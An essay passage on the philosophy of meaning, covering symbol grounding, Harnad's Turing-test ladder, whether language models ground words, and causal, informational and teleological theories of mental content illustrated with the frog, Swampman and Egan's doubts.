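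A word is definable from a set of known words if every word in its definition is either in the set or definable from it. A grounding set is a set from which the whole dictionary is definable, and a minimal grounding set is a grounding set with the fewest possible words. Here is a six-word dictionary whose definitions leave out all other words.

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse, stripe |
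| horse | animal |
| animal | food |
| food | animal |
| stripe | line |
| line | stripe |

No definition uses "zebra", so we can remove it without making any other word harder to learn. No remaining definition then uses "horse", so we can remove that too. The four words left are the dictionary's kernel. They form two circles, since "animal" and "food" define each other, and so do "stripe" and "line". A reader who knows neither word in a circle can't learn either from the dictionary, so she must already know one word from each circle. "Food" and "line" are enough. From "food" she can learn "animal" and then "horse", and from "line" she can learn "stripe", after which she can look up "zebra". The minimal grounding sets therefore have two words each, and there are four of them.

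A grounding set has to include at least one word from every circle of definitions. No known method finds the smallest such set quickly for every graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word and got these results.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
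| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, even after several days of computation. Each grounding set is about 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of the words. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with limited English, and their editors meant to define everything with a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words. They didn't quite keep to it, but in principle they could have used far fewer words.

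These numbers are surprisingly small, but they measure a rather limited kind of learning. In the six-word dictionary, "horse" counts as learned as soon as the reader knows "animal", though nobody could tell a horse from a cow from that alone. Real definitions contain more detail, but someone can understand every word in the definition of "oboe" and still not recognise one. The method also ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that a grounding set would be enough "in principle, though not necessarily in practice". The studies do show that a dictionary depends on a few circles of definitions, and that a learner who broke those circles by learning some words outside the dictionary could reach every other entry.

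### A ladder of Turing tests

A machine could have a few grounded words and still be very unlike a person, so Harnad also needed to say how much grounding is enough. He answered by extending Turing's test beyond conversation. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* he arranged the possible tests in a series of levels.

| Level | What the machine has to match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess (the small "t" stands for "toy") |
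| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages |
| T3 | T2, and everything a person can do with the things the messages are about |
| T4 | T3, and the internal workings of the brain and body |
| T5 | A person in every physical respect, down to the molecules |

Each test from T2 upwards lasts a lifetime, so fooling a few judges for an evening isn't enough to pass. Harnad rejects T2 partly because of Searle's argument and partly because even letters can involve more than words. A pen-pal might enclose a blue object and ask what the recipient thinks of its colour, and a computer without sensors would have no way to see it.

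Harnad thinks T4 and T5 are too strict. In his example, you learn today that engineers built nine of your close friends, all of whom you have known for forty years. Three match people only in what they can do (T3), three also match in their internal workings (T4), and three are made of the same molecules as you (T5). Harnad expects you to say that you couldn't safely deprive any of them of their civil rights, which suggests that T3 is already the standard people use with one another.

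Searle thought the whole ladder was a mistake. He said that behaviour is evidence of a mind, but that a science of the mind is no more about behaviour than physics is about meter readings. Harnad accepted that a machine might pass T3 and have no mind. But Searle wanted a machine with the relevant powers of the brain, and in *Harnad responds* Harnad asked how we are to know which powers those are. He proposed starting with the powers a machine needs in order to do what people do. This is sensible advice for research, though it doesn't show that those powers produce meaning. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) found a conflict in Harnad's position. Harnad had written that no behaviour gives any evidence of consciousness. If that is so, it is hard to see why a test should be better for including more behaviour.

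The computer scientist Michael Dyer thought that T3 was unnecessary, because questions can test grounding too. In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, he suggested asking a machine how an apple feels when rubbed against the cheek, or how much of the left side of your face you can touch by reaching behind your neck with your right hand. To answer, he argued, the machine would need internal states that could control a body, or at least let it imagine having one. This was more plausible in 1990 than it is now, because language models can answer many such questions without a body. People disagree about whether the models do so by imagining anything or by drawing on what others have written.

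### Language models at T2

Harnad places language models at T2. In *Language writ large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, he argues that they have no direct grounding because they have never learned a category by dealing with its members. He adds that they have no indirect grounding either. The girl could learn "zebra" from a definition because she already knew what horses and stripes were, but a model has no grounded words to start from, so a definition only leads it to more words.

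Yet a model can provide grounding to others. If the girl had asked a chatbot what a zebra was, its answer would have served her as well as a zookeeper's. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad explains that the words of a definition have to be grounded for the learner but not for the source, which could equally be a printed dictionary. He regards the models' success at T2 as a kind of cheating that relies on an enormous set of crib notes written by people who knew what they were talking about. On this view, the model does not acquire the connection between those people's words and the world, though others dispute this.

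Harnad now also puts more weight on action. In 1990 he set motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that what he said about the senses would also apply to them. By late 2025 he held that a system must be able to do things with what its words refer to, not just receive inputs and name them. He now describes a category as a set of things that one must respond to in one way and not another, such as by eating them or running away from them, and naming them is only one possible response.

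*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree, and assumes that taking in pictures as well as text gives a model a shallow form of it. Harnad's 1990 scheme seems to support a graded view. A network that has learned from corrections to name horses in photographs has something very like what he called a categorical representation of a horse. The network is nowhere near passing T3, but it is hard to argue that its word "horse" is no more grounded than the word in a dictionary.

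### Abstract words

Harnad (2025), in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, answers critics who have often said that sensing and acting can't ground words like "justice" and "democracy" because nobody can point to what they name. He observes that every dictionary defines "justice", and a learner who has grounded the words in the definition can learn "justice" from it. The German word "Schadenfreude", meaning glee at another's misfortune, is an easier case. A child can learn "glee" from seeing people who look and act gleeful and have reason to be, and can learn "misfortune" from examples or from simpler words.

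Harnad also denies that concrete words differ in kind from abstract ones. Even learning "purple" requires abstraction, which means ignoring some features, such as the shape and size of purple things, in favour of others. Words like "if" have no referents, only rules of use, so he thinks the grounding problem does not arise for them.

The dictionary studies complicate the simplest version of this answer, in which the words grounded directly are concrete ones like "horse" and "apple". The core, the large group of mutually defining words that makes up most of the kernel, is on average less concrete than the smaller groups around it, and every minimal grounding set that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found includes words from both. A learner with one of these sets would therefore have to ground some fairly abstract words directly. She could avoid this by learning more than the minimum, as children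 surely do.

"Justice" also remains hard because two people can accept the same dictionary definition and still disagree about whether a particular fine is just. Harnad rightly says that all categories outside logic and mathematics are approximate. But people who argue about a fine give each other reasons, and the conceptual role account explains that better than any filter could.

### What a sensor adds

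Searle objected that the output of a transducer is "still just syntax". A digital camera pointed at a horse, for example, gives the computer a grid of numbers. If an engineer unplugs the camera and supplies the same numbers from a recording, the program goes through exactly the same steps, so nothing in those steps shows that there was ever a horse.

Dyer used a similar point to defend computers. One could simulate the robot, its room and the chair in front of it, and feed the simulated brain every signal that real eyes would have sent. If a real robot's word "chair" has meaning, he saw no reason why the simulated robot's word should lack it. He added that computers are already full of transducers, since every keyboard and transistor turns one physical state into another.

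Both men are right that the sensor makes no difference to the program's steps, but Dyer's simulation contains no chair. The real robot's states depend on an actual chair, change when someone moves it and would be wrong if someone removed it without the robot detecting the change. Sensors can therefore affect what a state is about even if they leave the processing unchanged. A transistor inside a computer converts energy, as a sensor does, but it does not connect the word "chair" to chairs.

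The objection is a bigger problem for Harnad's answer to the Chinese Room argument. If a robot consists of a digital camera and a program, the man in its head can do everything except the camera's work, and it would be strange if understanding depended on the one component he can't replace. Harnad replies that a large part of the nervous system, not just the eye, consists of sensory and motor transduction and of analog copies, which preserve the pattern of what the senses receive instead of turning it into arbitrary symbols. His robot would have such copies all the way in from its sensors, so it would differ both from the robot Searle described and from most real robots, whose networks run on ordinary digital chips.

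Searle also argued that if "grounding" is just another word for content, we don't need it, and if it isn't, it is irrelevant. But grounding can help to explain content without being the same thing, just as the link between a fuel gauge and the tank explains why the gauge is about the petrol. Harnad himself was less sure that grounding could explain everything. He asked whether a grounded robot's symbols would have intrinsic meaning or only a "stronger" kind of borrowed meaning. He thought we couldn't find out by experiment, since on his view only a conscious mind has intrinsic meaning.

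### From identifying to referring

Suppose a robot says "horse" whenever its filter responds. The filter may respond to a bronze statue, a good photograph or a mule at dusk as well as to horses, and each time it also responds to a pattern of light on the camera. Why should the word refer to horses, and not to horse-shaped things or to the pattern? And if the robot calls the mule a horse, why is that a mistake, when we could equally say that its word means "horse or mule at dusk" and that the robot was right?

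Harnad discussed a case from Saul Kripke that makes the difficulty worse. People might have introduced the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and later discovered that some of it was fool's gold, so that their old ways of identifying gold no longer worked. Every sample they had used could even have been fool's gold. Harnad accepted that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. But in that case their filter did not determine what the word referred to, because it responded to the wrong stuff every time. Twin Earth leads to the same conclusion, since two women with identical filters for a clear, drinkable liquid refer to different liquids.

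Harnad replied that he was interested in how people learn to recognise a category, not in what ultimately makes something gold. Filters are provisional, and a learner revises them when they fail. This describes learning well, but it assumes a standard by which a filter can fail. The filter can't supply that standard, because it only produces responses and doesn't determine which are correct. In Harnad's account, the standard comes from correction during learning. A teacher who already knows what horses are can correct the learner, but then the standard is still the teacher's. Consequences can also correct a learner, without a teacher. Someone who eats the wrong mushroom falls ill whatever anybody calls it, and if she recovers she will sort mushrooms differently. What her word "edible" refers to then seems to depend on how she learned to sort mushrooms and what the sorting was for, and examining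 her current filter might reveal neither.

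## The answer that meaning comes from causal history and function

Several theories extend the point about the mushroom eater's word "edible" to internal states in general. On these theories, a state is about whatever it is connected to in the right way, through causes, history or function. An example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, shows the appeal. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera.

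These theories try to explain aboutness without assuming it. A biologist or an engineer should be able to describe the connection that makes a representation about something without using words like "means" or "refers".

### Carrying information

Twelve rings in a tree stump are a sign that the tree lived for twelve years. On the simplest definition, a state R carries information about X when the occurrence of R changes the probability of X:

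P(X | R) ≠ P(X)

The standard example in this literature is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Let R be the activity in the frog's visual system that triggers this response. Suppose someone checks the frog at 1,000 moments and gets these (invented) results.

| | R occurs | R does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly within reach | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No fly within reach | 19 | 931 | 950 |
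| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

At a randomly chosen moment, the chance of a fly is 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. It rises to 45 in 64, or about 70 per cent, when R occurs, and falls to 5 in 936, or about half a per cent, when R does not. So R carries a good deal of information about flies.

But R also carries information about many other things, such as the season and the pattern of light on the frog's retina. The relation also holds in both directions, since R makes a fly about 14 times more likely, and a fly makes R more likely by the same factor, raising its probability from 6.4 to 90 per cent. Yet the fly does not represent anything in the frog's brain.

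Fred Dretske used a stricter definition in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, a state carries the information that X only if the probability of X, given that state, is 1. By that standard R does not carry the information that a fly is present, because 19 of its 64 occurrences happened without one. Dretske's definition also implies that information is never false. If Colleen's spots carry the information that she has measles, then she has measles. But anyone can say "Colleen has measles" when she doesn't, and a theory of content has to allow for such false statements.

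### The frog that is never wrong

Suppose an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, and the frog swallows it. We would naturally say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. But on the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since both flies and pellets cause R, it means "fly or pellet", and the frog made no mistake. If a passing bee also causes R, then R means "fly, pellet or bee", and the frog is not mistaken about the bee either.

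Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1984, because a phrase of the form "A or B" is a disjunction. Cummins describes the problem this way: "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

A similar problem arises about distance. Light from the fly also causes R, so the theory must explain why R represents the fly and not the light. The same problem arose for Harnad's robot, whose filter responded to a pattern of light as well as to horses. People plainly represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which she would not do if she were representing only a pattern on her retina.

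Stampe suggested that only the causes that operate in normal conditions should count towards what an internal state represents. This excludes fog and hallucinogenic drugs, but a healthy frog in good light still snaps at pellets. We could define normal conditions as those in which the frog makes no mistakes, but that would use the notion of a mistake to explain what a mistake is.

### Dretske: what the state learned to indicate

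Dretske's later answer relies on function. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same column could measure either. The instrument is a thermometer because its function is to indicate temperature. A state that has the function of indicating something can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump.

In 1986 Dretske tested this idea on ocean bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This apparent mistake is a real one only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they still do so perfectly.

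Dretske concluded that a creature has determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a frog could keep learning new ways to find flies, such as by their buzz, their smell or the twitch of a leaf. The set of sounds, smells and images that R indicated would keep growing, but R would indicate flies throughout. R would therefore be about flies, and the frog would be wrong about the pellet. If the frog has only one inborn way of detecting prey, this proposal gives R no determinate content. This is awkward because much of human perception also seems to be inborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement by 1988, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

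Fodor objected that appealing to learning does not exclude "fly or pellet". Suppose the frog finishes learning on Monday and meets its first pellet on Tuesday. A pellet on Monday would also have set off R, so we could equally say that the frog had learned to detect flies or pellets. A teacher's intentions could exclude the pellets, but then the standard would be the teacher's, as it was with Harnad's learner.

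Defenders of Dretske's view can reasonably reply that consequences would correct the frog, as they did the mushroom eater. If the frog had swallowed pellets during training, it would have got no food from them, and its responses might have changed. But this reply relies on what the frog gains by responding, not only on what its state indicates.

### Fodor: which connection depends on which

Fodor wanted a theory that did not rely on functions. In his view, the word-like state in someone's head that means *dog* gets that meaning because dogs cause it, and other things cause it only because dogs do. A fox in poor light makes her think "dog" because it looks like a dog. If dogs did not cause the thought, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs could still cause it if foxes did not. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. It allows for mistakes because foxes can cause the thought without being part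 of its meaning.

More exactly, a state S means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything else causes S, that connection depends on the connection between Xs and S, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came earlier.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation is not a thought about food.

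To apply the theory to the frog, we have to ask what would happen if each connection failed.

| Change | Do flies still cause R? | Do pellets still cause R? |
|---|---|---|
| The frog stops responding to small, dark, moving things | No | No |
| Flies become large and pale | No | Yes |
| Pellets become large and pale | Yes | No |

For R to mean "fly", losing the fly connection would have to remove the pellet connection too, as in the first row, and losing the pellet connection would have to leave the fly connection in place, as in the third. Cummins makes this objection with mice and shrews, arguing that Fodor gets the asymmetry only by imagining one sort of change for mice and another for shrews. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he thinks the resulting account no longer explains why the state means "mouse".

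Both of the frog's connections depend on its response to small, dark, moving things, so Fodor's test favours that as the content of R, which would mean the frog was right about the pellet. But if the frog detects prey only by sight, that response depends in turn on its response to a certain pattern on the retina, and the same test would make R about the pattern. Fodor's theory also has trouble with causes inside the skull. For example, an electrode could presumably set off R whether or not flies did, which would break the second condition.

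The theory works better for human concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that a person's beliefs about dogs help connect her thought with dogs but are not part of the thought's content. Two people with very different beliefs can therefore both think about dogs, which is hard to explain if every inference contributes to meaning.

Cummins gives another example that is hard to explain by present causes or their dependence on one another. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that nobody has seen one for generations, so the children practise catching shrews instead. One of them, Broomhilda, has an internal state that only shrews have ever caused, and she couldn't recognise a mouse. Yet the state seems to be about mice, because the purpose of the training is to catch one.

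### Millikan: what the state is for

Ruth Millikan's theory, one of the earliest versions of teleosemantics, starts from a state's function. She treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer, which evolution or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy otherwise. So the splash means that there is danger at that place and time.

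In general, Millikan takes a signal's content to be the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why it exists today. Its job, or function, is roughly the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. The relevant selection can be recent, so a penguin's flippers do not have the function of flight, even though its ancestors used their forelimbs to fly. The selection also need not be biological, because learning can preserve what works too.

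Signals usually form a system, with a rule that connects each one to a state of the world. A honeybee that has found nectar dances for the other bees. The direction of one part of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and the length of that part to its distance. If that part lasts longer, the dance therefore indicates a different distance, even if no bee has ever danced for exactly that long.

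In the frog, the visual system produces R and the tongue mechanism consumes it. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it did so in the past when R coincided with food. So R means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. This also settles the problem about distance, because R's meaning depends on what fed the frog, which was the food and not the pattern of light.

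Millikan's account allows R to be an unreliable sign of food. Even if only one occurrence of R in ten had led to a meal, selection could still have favoured the mechanism, as long as a wasted flick of the tongue did the animal little harm. Dretske's 1981 definition required certainty, so it excluded signals that are useful but often wrong.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a story to show that Millikan's theory can give a state the wrong content. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. By Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of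 snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. Pietroski thinks they are plainly representing red.

Millikan accepts the result, and says we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics gives the answer that Pietroski wanted. For Neander, a sensory state represents what the system has the function of *responding* to. A frog's eyes cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so selection could not have favoured a response to nutrition. On her account, R means that something small, dark and moving is present, so the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at the pellet. The frog can still be wrong in other cases, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own limbs.

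### Shea: relations that a system exploits

Cognitive scientists often explain how a person, an animal or a machine performs a task by positing internal representations (Martínez, *Mental Representation*, 2025). *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) sets out a theory of content based on these explanations. Shea thinks researchers understand how brains and computers process representations, but are "still a bit iffy" about how the representations get their meaning. This gap matters to science as well as philosophy. Psychologists disagree, for instance, about whether infants represent what other people believe or only keep track of what those people do.

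Shea looks for three features in a system. The system produces some outcome robustly, that is, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. And the system achieves it using internal states that have useful relations to the world. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the system succeeds.

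One such relation is correlation. R correlates with food at a particular spot, which explains how the frog gets fed by striking there. Applied in the most natural way, Shea's account therefore gives R a content like "food there", so R misrepresents when a pellet triggers it. R also correlates with small, dark, moving things, but this explains the frog's success only indirectly, because those things are usually food.

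The other relation is structural correspondence. Rats have cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, that are active when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the connections among the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. If the rat uses those connections to choose a route, it is exploiting the match, much as a walker uses a map. A frog might need such a correspondence to plan a path across a pond, but not to snap at prey. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that exploiting such a correspondence makes a mechanism a distinctive kind of representation, unlike a mere detector.

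This requirement helps with Newman's objection that any large enough collection of things can have any structure. There are countless correspondences between a rat's brain and the world, but very few of them explain how the rat finds its way home. The requirement also answers the complaint that a town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, because people use the map to find their way around the town and not the reverse.

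Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify as robust, but one that also responds to light just barely does. It seems odd that a second trigger would bring a plant so much closer to having representations.

### Armstrong: how well one thing predicts another

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more practical criterion, which leaves out history and function. He counts an internal variable X as a symbol for an outside quantity x, within a stated set of environments, if knowing X allows one to predict x well in those environments. Grounding is then a matter of degree, because statisticians can measure how well X predicts x. One measure is the mutual information between the two variables, which is high when knowing one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other.

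Whether an internal reading tracks something in the world depends on the set of environments considered. In a laboratory with steady conditions, a thermostat's internal reading predicts the temperature of the room. In ordinary life, the sun may shine on the thermometer, or someone may replace the wire that connects it to the thermostat. The reading then no longer predicts the room's temperature, but it still matches the current in the wire. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is really measuring current. A person who wanted to know the temperature would notice the sunlight and move the thermometer into the shade, so her estimate stays accurate in more environments. A clever enough adversary could deceive her too, and Armstrong accepts that in such environments she may not truly understand temperature.

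The same test can separate the candidates for what R represents in the frog. In a pond where nearly everything small, dark and moving is a fly, R predicts flies and small, dark, moving things about equally well. In a laboratory, a fly might be within reach at 50 out of 1,000 moments, a small, dark, moving pellet at 450, and nothing at the other 500. If R occurs nine times out of ten for both flies and pellets and never otherwise, it occurs 45 times for a fly and 405 times for a pellet. Given R, the chance of a fly rises only from 5 to 10 per cent, while the chance of something small, dark and moving rises from 50 to 100 per cent.

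Armstrong's criterion is a good way to compare systems, and it explains why people who doubt that a machine understands something often look for a situation in which it fails. It also gives a reason to say that a person represents the temperature itself. Because she can switch thermometers, no single wire predicts her estimate in every environment. Dretske makes a similar point about learning new routes.

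But a state isn't wrong just because it predicts something poorly. When the sun heats the thermostat, the householder says its reading is too high. By Armstrong's test, the reading is only a poor symbol for temperature in that environment and a good one for current. To call it an error, we have to add that the thermostat's function is to keep the room warm, which no measure of correlation includes.

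### Too many answers about the frog

The theories give different contents for the same frog, and other philosophers have added more.

| Account | What R represents | Is the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Anything that causes it | No |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing determinate, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect flies | Only if it can |
| Fodor's test | Something small, dark and moving, or a pattern on the retina | No |
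| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Manolo Martínez | A fly | Yes |
| Shea | Food at a particular place | Yes |

Fodor thought this variety revealed a flaw in any appeal to natural selection. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark, moving things, and all such things there are flies, then a frog that catches one catches the other. Selection favours the frog under either description, so if we choose the description, we also choose the content.

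*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that biologists cannot treat the descriptions as interchangeable. A trait is adaptive because it solves a problem, and it does so only under some descriptions. Foraging theory generalises about animals that obtain food, not animals that catch dark specks. This reply helps to explain why selection favoured the tongue, but it doesn't settle which step of the process R represents. The frog gets food *by* catching dark specks, and selection favoured the whole sequence, from seeing the speck to digesting the fly.

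Millikan and Neander each choose a step on principle rather than leaving it to our preference, but they choose different steps. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this indeterminacy problem a leading reason people came to think the whole project might fail.

This indeterminacy may not be so serious for frogs. Daniel Dennett thinks there is no fact about which of these contents a frog's state has, and that this does no harm. Nothing in a frog's life depends on the difference between food and dark specks, since it has no way to respond to one without the other. A person can see what looks like a fly, learn that it is plastic and put down the swatter, so there is more reason to say that she represented it as a fly. If content becomes more determinate as behaviour becomes more flexible, the frog is not a good test of whether human thoughts have determinate content.

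### Egan's doubt

Frances Egan thinks the problem extends to human thoughts. In a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that none of the theories based on information or function picks out content as fine-grained as people assume their thoughts have. Whenever a cow causes a thought, so do a collection of undetached cow parts and a brief stage in the cow's life. Any causal or historical relation between the thought and the cow also seems to hold between the thought and these other things. The example comes from W. V. Quine, who asked how a linguist could discover that a foreign word meant "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part".

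Dan Ryder replied in the same discussion that the best explanation of how an object-tracking system evolved mentions objects, not their undetached parts, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. He admitted that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others. David Lewis relied on the same assumption to answer the permutation argument. It seems a fair assumption, because someone who rejects it will have trouble with explanations in physics too.

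Armstrong's approach suggests that we can treat "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as the same content if no situation a speaker could ever meet would distinguish them. If she also has internal states for *part* and *undetached*, we can check whether they become active when she says "rabbit".

Ken Aizawa objected that the cows and rabbits were only one example of a wider difficulty. He returned to the frog, which might manage to feed itself even if its eyes represented only moving black dots. This case is harder to dismiss than Quine's, because dots and flies are different things and the frog encounters one without the other.

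Egan's scepticism also applies to the idea of carrying information. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she considers the view that an internal state carries information just when an interpretation assigns it a content, as someone might assign numbers to the states of an adding machine. She asks for a further account of how assigning the content helps to explain what the system can do. Shea tries to provide one. The frog's success in feeding itself is a fact about the frog and its pond, and R's relation to food helps to explain that success regardless of who interprets R.

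### Swampman

Donald Davidson published the best-known objection to historical theories in 1987, although he held one himself. He imagined particles in a swamp coming together by accident to form an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and talks philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. But he has no history of evolution or learning. If content depends on such a history, Swampman has no beliefs and his remarks mean nothing, which most people find very hard to accept.

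Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. In 1700, water that was not H₂O seemed possible, but it was impossible because water is H₂O. Similarly, if having content consists in having a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible. The comparison shows how the intuition could be wrong, but not that it is wrong. Chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O, and the comparison provides no such evidence that content consists in history.

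David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, which contains no Swampmen, so it does not matter whether a Swampman could have thoughts. Critics answer that if a possible being could have content without selection, then content does not consist in selection.

Other philosophers change the account of function. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if it *would* contribute to the creature's fitness, whatever its past, which gives Swampman functions immediately. Shea lets a contribution to a creature's own survival count towards function, so Swampman would presumably start to acquire content once his internal states had helped to keep him alive. This seems a good compromise because it keeps a role for history without requiring millions of years of it, though it implies that Swampman's first few remarks are meaningless.

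The case is less far-fetched for machines. An engineer who copies a trained network also copies the results of its training, so the copy's states plausibly inherit the functions of the original's states. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the resulting network would behave exactly like the copy, but its states would have no content on a strictly historical theory.

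### Whether correlation can amount to meaning

Some critics think all these theories are wrong to start from correlation. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the tree has no thoughts about its age. These critics think adding more correlations will never produce meaning, just as Searle thought connecting a camera to a computer would only give the computer more symbols.

Eric Thomson replied in the discussion of Piccinini's post that nobody ever claimed information was sufficient. If it were, thermostats could think. Dretske began with information, which neuroscientists routinely measure in brains, and looked for what else is necessary. Function is the main candidate because it introduces a difference between success and failure.

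On Millikan's account, a representation can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. When the pellet goes past, the frog's eyes, nerves and tongue all work exactly as they did in its ancestors. R is false because the condition that used to make the response worthwhile is absent. A critic might object that failing is different from being false, since a heart that stops pumping is defective but hasn't made a false statement. This is a good point against any theory that treats error simply as malfunction, but Millikan's account distinguishes the two.

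Thoughts about things that have never affected anyone are harder to explain this way, since tomorrow cannot cause a thought about tomorrow. New inventions are also a problem, because natural selection has not had time to favour a concept of smartphones. Defenders reply that learning can give new concepts their functions, and that people combine simple concepts into new ones, as the girl in Harnad's example combined "horse" and "stripes". Nobody has yet worked this out in detail for the whole range of human thought.

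### Information, use and a standard of correctness

Despite their disagreements, many of these theories now share two conditions, which Millière and Buckner set out. Under the information condition, a state must reliably carry information about what it represents. Under the use condition, the system must use that information to guide its processing and behaviour, so that changing the state would change what the system does in an intelligible way.

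Tree rings meet the information condition but not the use condition, because the tree does nothing with them. A fuel gauge stuck at half fails the information condition, even if the driver uses it to plan a journey. The frog's R meets both conditions, because it carries information about flies and the frog would stop snapping at them if a surgeon prevented R from occurring. Researchers can test both conditions in artificial networks too, by reading a network's internal activity and then altering it.

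But R also carries information about the wider category of flies and pellets, and the frog uses that information in the same way. The two conditions therefore allow R to mean "fly or pellet", in which case the frog is never wrong. Millière and Buckner conclude that a theory must add a standard of correctness, and that theorists usually find one in function. On this view, what a state represents depends on what its function is to detect and guide, not on everything that causes it.

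A machine could get such a standard from its designers' intentions or from its own history of learning. Schank's programmers intended the string "hamburger" to stand for hamburgers. That gives the string a standard, but its meaning looks very much like the derived meaning of a word on a menu. Suppose instead that a kitchen robot learns to pick hamburgers from a tray because a control system strengthens whatever internal states led to success and weakens the others. People chose what counts as success, but the remaining states survived because they helped the robot find hamburgers. If one of them later leads the robot to pick up a bread roll, there is a reason to call that a mistake, and the reason doesn't depend on how anyone reads the robot's symbols. It is much less clear what function a system acquires if success means only predicting text.

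## Whether sensitive behaviour requires internal representations

An engineer could also try to build the kitchen robot without any state that stands for a hamburger. Its arm might swing towards anything round, brown and warm on the tray, and its fingers might close when something presses against them. The robot would still find hamburgers, and if someone slid the tray aside, the arm would follow. Many philosophers and psychologists think that behaviour which responds to the world in this way must come from computation over internal representations. Others disagree, both about robots and about much of what people do.

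The thesis is that a machine's behaviour is sensitive to a feature of its surroundings only if the machine has an internal state that represents the feature and computes its behaviour from that state. This is a necessary condition, so a machine could meet it and still behave foolishly. Jerry Fodor defended a similar view of minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that thinking is a computational process defined over mental representations. In 1980 he added a "formality condition", under which mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of the representations (quoted in Devitt 1991, *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*). On this view, a state can be about a hamburger, but only the state's formal properties help to move the arm, as in a computer.

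### Triggering, feedback and computation

Whether sensitive behaviour requires internal representations depends on what "sensitive" means. On the weakest standard, a stimulus only has to cause the response. A shop's door chime meets this standard because it rings when something breaks a beam of light, though it rings the same way for a customer, a dog or a falling box. A window that breaks when a ball hits it also meets the standard, so hardly anyone thinks that causing a response is enough.

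A thermostat does better because it corrects its response using feedback from its earlier actions. It turns the furnace on when the room is cold and turns it off once the furnace has warmed the room.

The thesis requires more than feedback. Suppose a householder on holiday reads a forecast of frost and asks a neighbour to turn on her heating. She hasn't felt the cold herself, but works out what to do from an internal state that represents tomorrow's temperature in a house she can't see.

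The thesis that sensitive behaviour requires internal representations would be true by definition if "sensitive" meant "computed from a representation". Its defenders therefore need examples of behaviour that everyone would call sensitive without knowing what produces it, such as steering round a chair or avoiding a dangerous rival. They then have to show that triggering and feedback couldn't produce this behaviour without representations.

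### A machine that looks up every reply

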